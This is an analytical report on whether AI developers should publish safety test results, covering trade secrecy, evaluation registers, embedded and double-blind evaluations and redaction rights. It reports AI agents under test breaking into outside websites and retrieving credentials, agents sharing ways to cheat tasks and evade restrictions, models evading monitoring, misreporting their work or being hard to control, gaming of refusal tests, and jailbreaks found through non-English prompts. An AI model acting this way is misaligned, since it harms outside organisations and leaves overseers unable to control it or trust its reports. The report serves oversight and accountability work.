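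Developers can also tailor a model to a test without seeing its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators may need to hide even their methods and metrics from the developer. If a developer knows that a safety test counts refusals, it can train the model to refuse more often. The score improves, but the model may still give dangerous help to someone who phrases the request differently.

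Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content consists of the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design includes what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does something similar for face recognition. It tests vendors' algorithms on photographs the vendors never see, then publishes detailed reports on each algorithm's performance.

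Other AI benchmarks differ in how much they publish. Stanford's HELM publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train on the questions. Scale AI's SEAL keeps its datasets and thresholds private and publishes only broad descriptions of the tasks. This protects the questions, but outsiders have to trust Scale AI. Truong and colleagues worry that a private firm may shape its benchmarks to suit the developers it ranks if it also sells them services.

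Economic theory gives some support for secrecy. A developer that knows a ranking gives 80% of the marks for coding and 20% for honesty will probably spend most of its effort on coding. If the evaluator says only that it will use either these weights or the reverse, the developer has a reason to work on both. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 model by the economist Florian Ederer and his co-authors in which such uncertainty can produce better results than any fully transparent scheme. This result assumes that the party under test knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths, and that it dislikes risk.

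The proposal doesn't settle how much of the scoring method should be public. Truong and colleagues put the scoring rules in the private content, yet they also list scoring criteria and "how scores are derived" among the things that should be public. Readers need to know whether a score of 90% means that the model got 90% of the answers right at the first attempt or that it succeeded at least once in ten tries. An evaluator could publish this information and still keep the answer key secret.

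A more serious limitation is that secrecy can't hide a developer's own test from the developer, which has the strongest incentive to tailor a model to the questions. Secrecy still stops other companies from training on the questions and keeps them from accidentally ending up in a future dataset. But the argument for secrecy is much stronger when an outside evaluator hides its questions from the developer. In either case, publishing the score doesn't spoil the test.

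### Customers' data and other people's uses

When a developer tests a model on a customer's data, the result depends on both the developer's model and the customer's records, which may contain personal information or reveal how the customer's business works. If a bank's fraud detector misses most fraudulent payments under £50, the bank has good reason to keep that out of a public report, because criminals would start keeping their payments below that amount. A hospital's test results may include extracts from patients' letters. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for contractual obligations and personal privacy, and either could apply in such cases.

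This argument doesn't apply to tests a developer ran on its own data before it had any customers. Even with a customer's tests, the developer can often disclose a fault without disclosing the customer's data. Suppose a hospital discovers that a model sometimes turns "no allergy to penicillin" into "allergy to penicillin" when it summarises a letter. Other hospitals that use the model need to know this, and the developer can warn them without naming the first hospital or quoting its letters. It could also publish the range of error rates across many customers. With only two or three customers, the range might reveal who they are, so the developer would need their permission.

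Developers can also argue that results from one customer would mislead everyone else. A model that summarises discharge letters accurately may do badly with legal contracts, and a deliberately hostile test may produce an alarming failure rate far above the rate in ordinary use. General test results can mislead readers too, especially when they look good. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far one result should change a reader's beliefs, given a fixed testing budget.

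Suppose a model either never fails or fails with probability *p* on each prompt. If it gets through *n* independent prompts without a failure, the result favours the first possibility by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, the factor is about 23,000, which is very strong evidence. If the suspected rate is instead one in a million, the factor is 1.001, and the result is almost uninformative. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

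A reader could badly misunderstand the sentence "we found no failures", and that risk is a reason to publish more about the test. Readers need the number of prompts to judge how much the result shows. They also need to know who the prompts were meant to imitate and which uses the result doesn't cover. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should make a study's limitations public for the same reason.

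### Which parts each reason covers

The table below shows where each reason gives a developer some ground for withholding part of a result, leaving the replies aside.

| Part of the result | Trade secrets | Security | Liability | Validity | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | If it reveals an unannounced capability | Rarely | If it shows that the developer suspected a fault | No | If it identifies the customer |
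| Headline outcome | Mainly before launch | If it points to an unfixed weakness | If it is bad | No | If it reveals the customer's business |
| Method | New techniques | Attack techniques | If the testing was poor | Details that help a developer tailor a model to the test | Details of the customer's business |
| Questions | If they were costly to write | If they are hazardous | Rarely | Yes | If they contain the customer's records |
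| Failures | Arguable | Until fixed, and longer for hazardous content | Yes | If they reveal the questions | If they contain the customer's records |
| Release decision | Before the announcement | Rarely | If managers knew of the fault | No | Rarely |

Liability stands out among the reasons for confidentiality because it applies to almost any unfavorable result. The more harm a fault could cause, the stronger the developer's legal motive to hide it and the greater the user's need to know about it. If developers withheld results whenever they feared lawsuits, they would therefore withhold the most important ones.

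The other four reasons seldom justify hiding that a developer tested a model already on sale. Competitors gain little from learning that it tested for bias or checked the model's knowledge of viruses, and test questions remain usable after the developer discloses that they exist. One exception is a test whose name might reveal an unannounced product, though this reason no longer applies once the product comes out. Another is that a customer might not want anyone to know it is considering AI for a particular job, but this justifies hiding only that customer's tests.

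Whether to withhold headline outcomes is harder to decide. The Forum accepts that even a general finding may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new biological threat or a weakness that attackers could exploit. In that case the developer could still publish a broad risk level, or delay the finding until it has fixed the weakness. Before launch, competitors might also learn from a score that a capability is possible. Once the developer advertises that capability, it can hardly claim that the capability's existence is secret. None of these reasons would justify withholding an ordinary error rate or bias score for a released product.

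A promise to mark redactions, like Anthropic's, lets readers know about passages the company removed, but not about tests that never appeared in the draft. Reuel and colleagues would have reports state what limited publication and how the developer dealt with the risk of reporting only favourable tests, and note any use of cryptographic commitments. To make a commitment, a developer computes a short code from its results file and publishes the code immediately. The code doesn't reveal the results, but when the developer later releases the file, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. A commitment wouldn't help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot today, but it would make it harder for the developer to alter a bad result later or pretend that it had never run the test.

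## The case for publishing test results

Most reasons for confidentiality still allow a developer to publish at least a headline result. Advocates of publication make four main arguments. Some people affected by a system can learn about a test only if the result is public. Outsiders can't check a claim without the evidence for it. A developer that picks which results to publish can mislead readers without writing anything false. Models that never go on sale usually get no system card, although they can still cause harm.

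### People who have no contract

Developers provide user guides and customer documents to people they have contracts with. Rejected job applicants and shoppers whose order details leak have no contract with the developer, so they learn only what someone publishes or what the developer's customer chooses to pass on.

In 2026, organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test were in a similar position. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, even they described the incident "based on public reporting". Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. In a letter citing the New York Times, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained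 that OpenAI dictated the terms of that outside review and limited it to one week of data.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases and found that its agents had also entered Australian government websites. One, run by the agency Services Australia, was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

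| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the records show. An OpenAI agent enters the portal during a test. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there notices that day. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, who find the email in a daily sweep |
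| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | The public, from the Prime Minister |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the intrusion and about four weeks after recording it. It attributed the four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

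The extra weeks didn't make the notice complete either. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in a fuller account later that month, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Developers have good reason to warn the owner privately first in these cases, since a public warning might lead attackers to a weakness before the owner has fixed it. The Australian government also wanted some control over the timing, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But a private warning works only if the developer knows whom to warn and the recipient reads it. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents.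 Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. If OpenAI had said publicly early on that agents under test had been entering outside websites to look for statistics, without naming any site, other agencies would have had a reason to check their own logs.

Private warnings also depend on how the developer classifies an event. In May, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits, which Reuters reported on 4 September. OpenAI had known about the incident but had not disclosed it, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki activity as another example of a type of misalignment (AI behaviour that nobody intended) it had already documented, whereas another case had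 gone through its normal process for security incidents and become public the next day. OpenAI has since conceded that "our misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the regulator knew before the newspapers did.

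The incidents support prompt disclosure of what a model did to outsiders, but that is only one kind of test result. A system card full of benchmark scores would not have helped Services Australia. The delay in disclosure probably did little harm to ordinary Australians, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Developers usually publish the results of dangerous-capability tests to support a claim, for example that a model can't give a novice much help with a biological weapon. Critics of the reports from 2025 objected that developers often didn't explain how the scores supported the claim. OpenAI's report on o3 gave the results of four biology tests, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices, but it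 didn't explain why these scores fell short of that point or what score would have reached it. Google DeepMind reported the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison.

A low score may also reflect a weak test. To draw out a model's full ability, testers have to give it suitable tools and several attempts, a process they call elicitation. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but its original scores were poor evidence of that.

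Suppose a card reports that a model solved 35% of a set of laboratory problems, "below our threshold of concern". Readers can't assess that claim unless they know what the threshold was, when and why the developer chose it, and whether the model had the tools a real attacker would have. If the card explained that the developer set the threshold at 50% before the test because trained biologists score about that, a critic could object that novices with a search engine score only 10%, so 35% is already a lot of help.

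By 2026 developers were more open about their doubts. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, a finding that Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted when the model came out in September.

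Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 explains more about how sure the company is. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident than before in one of its assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

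This candour answers only part of the criticism. Once a model is too capable for its tests to measure, a rating such as "low" depends mostly on the judgement of the developer's staff, so readers have a greater need to see the reasoning. Outsiders also cannot repeat many of the remaining measurements, as Simula found with the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Developers might reply that a safety judgement draws on many pieces of evidence, some of them hazardous. Hazard is a reason to withhold some details, but not a threshold or a human comparison score. Developers might also reply that if they published a threshold, their staff might adjust a model until it scored just below it. But those staff, who are best placed to adjust the model, already know the threshold. Publishing it would at least let others notice if one model after another scored just under it, or if the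 threshold changed.

### Tests that go unreported

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, and its model scores 94, 91, 88, 76, 71, 69, 64, 58, 49 and 40 out of 100. The average is 70, but if the developer publishes only the best three scores, readers see an average of 91. A competitor's model scores between 70 and 80 on each of the same tests and averages 75. Judged by average score, the competitor's model is safer, but if the competitor publishes all ten scores, its model will look worse by 16 points, even though every score published by either company is true.

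Omitting results also makes a reported pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe model passes any one test half the time, a safe model passes 90% of the time, and the tests are independent. If a developer runs three tests, a safe model is about six times as likely as an unsafe one to pass them all (0.9³ ÷ 0.5³). If the developer runs ten tests and reports only three passes, that ratio drops to about 1.06, because even an unsafe model has roughly a 95% chance of passing at least three. "Our model passed three safety tests" would be accurate in both cases, so readers need to know how many tests the developer ran.

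Nobody knows how often AI developers withhold test results, because the evidence would itself be unpublished. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Audit Cards* (2025) that companies in many fields have strong incentives to influence how their audits are reported. Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a developer ran the tests at all. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card didn't mention any tests for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that "we have no way to know" whether DeepSeek skipped the tests or kept the results private.

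Two proposals for standard reports would make omissions easier to see. One is the evaluation card of Reuel and colleagues, which brings together information on a benchmark, how it was run and which model was tested. The design draws on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use AI tests. A public website builds the cards from existing records and flags missing settings, scores that only the developer has reported, and scores that aren't comparable because the testers used different set-ups. For the median benchmark, 10.7% of the documentation the scheme looks for was available.

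Audit cards cover the circumstances of a test. Staufer and colleagues want each report to include:

- who the evaluators were, with their expertise and background;
- what they tested, and for what purpose;
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, time, computing power and money they had;
- how they were chosen and who paid them;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

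Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a careful test with a thin report would score badly. But without details of time and access, readers can't tell whether a test that found no problems took months or two days.

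Neither kind of card would reliably reveal the seven missing tests in the example. Evaluation cards are voluntary, and the website collects only information that is public in some form. Reuel and colleagues leave test plans to separate preregistration systems, in which researchers file a plan before they see any results. Such a register would address the problem more directly. The developer would list the tests it intended to rely on for a release decision, with dates, and later add each test's outcome or the reason it is missing.

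The developers' best reply is that publishing every result would bury the important ones in a thousand pages of others. They test many versions of a model during training, and some tests turn out to be broken. A faulty scoring program, for example, can make a harmless model look dangerous. This is a convincing argument against publishing everything, but a weak argument against a register with one line per test, where a developer could write "withdrawn, scoring error" next to a broken one. However, a developer could try a test informally and register it only if the model did well, and readers couldn't detect this from the register alone.

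### Models that never go on sale

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would hold the model back. The public knows about the test results only from statements to the press by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. CBS News reported that the model fell short in staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, and in how it told users about its work. According to Mother Jones, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, about which steps it had taken. But it was less prone to "laziness", the industry's word for taking shortcuts or giving up when a task gets difficult.

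These statements give the direction of the results but not their size. If OpenAI could compare the two models for honesty, it presumably has some measure of how often the older one, GPT-6 Astra, misreports its own work. Customers who rely on that model would clearly find the figure useful.

Other information about unreleased models has come out in even smaller pieces. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a newsletter writer in August that the models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A November Axios report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic cited anonymous sources who described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Outsiders cannot independently judge how serious this is because the details of the models remain secret, as Inc. Russia observed. The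 public does hear about some of the models' successes. The same Axios report credited an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to prove hundreds of mathematical results, according to Daily Sabah.

Employees at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do this and publish system cards only for products, the public will know least about the most capable models. Keeping models internal wouldn't protect people outside the companies. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, since its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

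Developers can object that publishing a card for every internal model would be impractical. Anthropic says it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Detailed results could show competitors which ideas had worked, and the results might soon be out of date. By 18 November OpenAI was describing GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed while it brought the model up to its safety standards, so September's results may not apply to whatever it eventually releases.

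This is a good argument against publishing a full card for each experiment, but it is weaker for a model that a company's staff already use every day. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, describes an unreleased "Model 2" that employees use heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one between two earlier models, and wrote that it had no plans to release Model 2. These few details let people outside the company know that the model exists and ask about its risks. A developer could publish similar information about any model that its staff use widely or that has entered someone else's systems, regardless of what the developer must report to the authorities.

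### Headline findings, methods and test questions

The case for publication is strongest for headline findings. An applicant who suspects a recruitment tool of treating women worse needs to know how much its acceptance rates for men and women differ, but she does not need the invented applications that the testers submitted. An agency needs to know that an agent has entered its website and what it took. The developer can privately send any technical details the agency may need to repair the site. Competitors would learn very little about how to build a model from a finding that a shelved one exceeds its authorisation.

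Developers should also describe their test methods so that readers can check their claims. Nobody can assess a headline finding such as "the model is safe" without knowing how many questions the test contained, how many attempts and which tools the model had, what state its safeguards were in, how its results compared with those of humans, and what threshold was used. The public isn't entitled to every procedure, however. A developer with a new test for sabotaged code could publish how many planted faults the test caught and how many false alarms it raised, but keep the procedure secret. Readers would have to trust those two figures, but they would know much more than if the developer reported only that the model had passed.

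These arguments give little support for publishing full question sets. A register needs only the name, date and outcome of each test. Anyone checking whether the questions measure what the developer claims does need to read them, or at least a fair sample, since a developer could choose an unusually good example to publish. But a few qualified people outside the company could do this, and the developer could still use the questions to test its next model.

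## The case for showing results only to regulators and outside evaluators

Some test material would help attackers or stop being useful once published, yet someone outside the company needs to check it. A regulator or outside evaluator could read the full results in confidence and tell the public what they conclude. Other industries already do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A bank's customers can't read its loan files, but they benefit if an examiner notices that too many of the loans are bad.

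Most of the harms developers fear come from publication. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) distinguishes publication from confidential disclosure to regulators and accepts that publication raises valid concerns about reverse engineering and competition. A rival can't copy a test method that only an inspector has read, unless the inspector leaks it.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, proposes a moderate version of this position in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the system. By default, though, it recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold only what could help attackers or spoil the test.

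The public needs at least that much, because a bare conclusion can hide weak evidence. ISED calculates that if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model that gets 87 right may be no better. If an evaluator announced only that the rival was safer, readers couldn't tell that the difference might be due to chance.

### Stewards instead of exceptions to trade secrecy

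Trade secret law is an obstacle to publication, and some critics favour an exception for information that matters to the public. In Lawfare, for example, Hattingh criticised bills that protect trade secrets without qualification because they would let companies redact safety-critical information from published safety documents.

Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, argue that the public has good democratic and economic reasons to know about AI systems, even when people lack technical expertise. But they reject exceptions as the remedy because these would probably lead to "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They would instead bring third parties into decisions about transparency to act as stewards of the public interest.

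A law that removed trade secret protection from information "of significant public interest" could fail in three ways when applied to a biosecurity test. A journalist and the developer's lawyers might disagree about whether the test method qualified, and neither would know until a court ruled. If the court read the exception broadly, the developer might have to publish the whole method when readers needed only the number of questions and the threshold. And the exception would achieve nothing if no outsider knew the test existed. A steward with access to the developer's files could find the test, ask for the parts that mattered, and check again when the model changed.

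An exception gives members of the public a right of their own, while a steward acts for them. If the steward is timid, depends on the industry for work or has promised to stay silent, the public is no better informed. Exceptions and stewards can also coexist. A steward could discover that a document exists, and a court could order its release if the steward refused to act.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) proposes that a public authority decide whether something is a trade secret. The developer would have to prove its claim, and the authority would record its reasons and allow as much disclosure as possible. The developer or its opponents could challenge the decision. The proposal draws partly on a data-protection case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a company defeat a request for information just by invoking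 trade secrecy. The paper is mainly about the summary of training data that EU law requires developers to publish. The procedure could naturally be extended to test results, because a developer has the same incentive to call an embarrassing result a secret.

### Testing under a non-disclosure agreement

Most outside evaluators test a model from their own offices. They first sign a contract with the developer that covers what they may use, what they must keep secret, and how they store and delete their notes. The developer gives them access to the model through an API, which connects their computers to the developer's servers. This may be an unreleased version, or one without the usual safeguards so that the evaluators can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. After testing, they send the developer their findings. The developer corrects factual errors and asks for redactions,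 and the evaluators publish what the contract allows.

Without such a contract, outsiders could hardly measure an unreleased model. But access to the model alone reveals little about the company. An evaluator might find that a model tries to escape its test environment in two runs out of 100. To judge how dangerous that is, the evaluator would also need to know whether the company's alarms would go off and whether anyone would respond. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on internet access, a containment failure that testing the model's answers might never have revealed.

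A non-disclosure agreement also gives the developer only limited protection. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court may be able to order the release of board minutes, incident reports and other records once the developer has shared them. They suggest that contracts set out how both sides respond to such an order, for example by asking the court to keep sensitive passages confidential. A company that fears lawsuits more than competitors may still prefer not to share anything.

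### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator can attack internal systems, question staff, and read logs and incident reports. Comparing these sources can reveal contradictions. For example, a written procedure might require someone to review every alarm, while the person on duty admits that most go unread.

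METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 is the best example of what this access adds. Its employee found that Anthropic monitored only agent activity with a particular label and missed activity with another. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another fault had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. The repair didn't depend on public disclosure. This is good evidence that confidential review can improve safety, but Anthropic had invited the reviewer in, and a company that repairs a fault in a day may be unusually cooperative.

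The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was more limited. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days on site and spent six, after OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions from earlier drafts. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Someone told only that two independent organisations had investigated would probably imagine a more thorough inquiry.

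A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may wait until it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, which would also let evaluators check whether fixes still work after the systems change. But people who share an office for months may become reluctant to embarrass one another. Evaluators could rotate, or have colleagues who never work on site review their findings.

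What the public learns from a review depends on what the evaluator publishes:

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Even the fact that a review took place |
| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | All the findings |
| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Most of the evidence |
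| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | Redacted passages |

A statement alone can do harm by leading readers to assume that a company with inspectors on site must be safe, even when the inspectors have found serious faults they can't mention. A summary avoids the worst of this, but the developer can still press for omissions. It might argue, for example, that a near miss doesn't belong in the summary because nobody got hurt.

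Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause, which a contract could combine with either kind of report. It lets the developer block the findings but requires disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. A nervous developer might agree to a review only on these terms. Suppose a developer hosts ten reviews and three find a serious problem. The developer blocks those three reports, plus a harmless one that its lawyers dislike. The public sees the six favourable reports and also learns the purpose and dates of the four blocked reviews, which the developer could have hidden completely without the exit clause. Journalists can ask about the blocked reviews, but they can't tell which three found serious problems, and users remain exposed to the faults until the developer repairs them.

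The clause is better than complete silence but much worse than a right to publish. It might be reasonable for a first trial with a developer that has never given outsiders access. If it were permanent, the developer could remove the reports the public most needs. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee against that.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that receives them could train on them. A promise not to record the questions helps only if everyone keeps it. The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model, but it will usually refuse because a stolen copy could be very valuable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run a test without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

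The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the data. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and the signature comes from a secret key inside the chip. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
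3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a dummy model or dummy test for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that analyses the answers. Either side can black out parts of its code, and a checking program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
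5. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves the run. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed. The machine then shuts the enclave down.

The approved list in step four lets an evaluator check a developer's code without reading it. The code may contain trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't read it has to worry that it will copy the questions and send them to the developer. Even secret code consists of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are not secret themselves, so the evaluator can learn that the code performs only harmless operations without learning their order.

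The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat the encryption if they worked together, and so could anyone who extracted the chip's secret key. Each side still has to trust that neither will happen.

Trask and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model whose inner workings are not public. They used reserve questions, which no model had ever processed, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent non-profit, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context for another test of the same model.

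The trial showed that two organisations were willing to put a real commercial model and a real secret benchmark into the same enclave. An earlier attempt, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, had used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of test data. But the trial didn't show how safe Gemini is, since Trask and colleagues report no scores. They also didn't compare the result with an ordinary test of the same model, so readers can't tell whether secrecy affected the result.

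The protection was also weaker than in the ideal procedure. Google's software contained proprietary parts that the engineers found too difficult to replace, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the software. The evaluator therefore had to trust the company whose model it was testing, though the method is meant to reduce that trust. Google employed half of the people who wrote the paper, so a repetition on another company's cloud would be useful.

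The trial used a single graphics processor. Larger models would need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review was a bigger obstacle than computing power. The procedure also seems better suited to a fixed set of questions than to an investigation like METR's, where the evaluator chooses each step after seeing the last result.

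Double-blind evaluation prevents a developer from training on the test questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will publish the results. Trask and colleagues open with the example of a developer that privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published only the best score. The developer could do the same with 27 double-blind tests if the contract let it choose which results to release. Each published score would be more trustworthy, but the selection would still mislead readers.

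### Whether the evaluator may speak

All of these arrangements depend on the evaluator being free to report what it found. If the developer can change or suppress the conclusion, the public sees only what the company chose to announce, even if the evaluator's name is on it.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the written safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest on transparency about evaluation results, with 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft with 64% each and Google DeepMind with 43%. The lowest score was 0%. All 12 developers scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

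The policies were also weak on other kinds of outside checking. No developer scored above 25% on letting third parties examine or contribute to its test procedures. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review covered whether the company had followed its procedures and explicitly excluded whether the outcomes were good. Under such terms, an evaluator could confirm that a developer ran every test in its policy without saying whether the model was dangerous.

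The grades measure written promises, and developers can behave better or worse than they promise, so a grade of zero doesn't show that a company has ever censored anyone. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report is evidence of better behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questions and shared information that wasn't public. METR could also publish its report without their approval, so the developers evidently can accept such terms.

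OpenAI kept much more control over the report on the Hugging Face attack. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so that right could have covered nearly every finding. METR and Redwood still published a long report and explained how much the redactions mattered, so OpenAI clearly didn't use the right to its limit, but readers had to rely on its restraint. This wider power is also worrying because OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, so the company had more to lose than it did in a survey of four companies.

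Even a report that needs no approval can have gaps. The Frontier Risk Report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. A general note that omissions exist is honest, but a reader who doubts a particular conclusion can't tell whether missing context is the reason.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed narrower redaction rules for embedded evaluators. The developer could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This is clearly better than a right to redact anything non-public, although the commercial ground could still let developers withhold many unfavourable findings. A finding that a model often lies about its work could drive customers away, and the developer's lawyers could sincerely call that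 commercially sensitive. The rule would work better if the commercial ground covered only information that competitors could use to build or improve a product, such as a new training method. Failure rates would rarely qualify.

### Governments that keep results closed

A regulator seems a safer recipient than an evaluator who hopes for more work from the developer, because the regulator doesn't depend on the developer for business. But governments have their own reasons to withhold results.

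In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, they could get information about joining terrorist groups from Meta's Llama by writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The team completed a report, but NIST hadn't published it when the article came out the following year.

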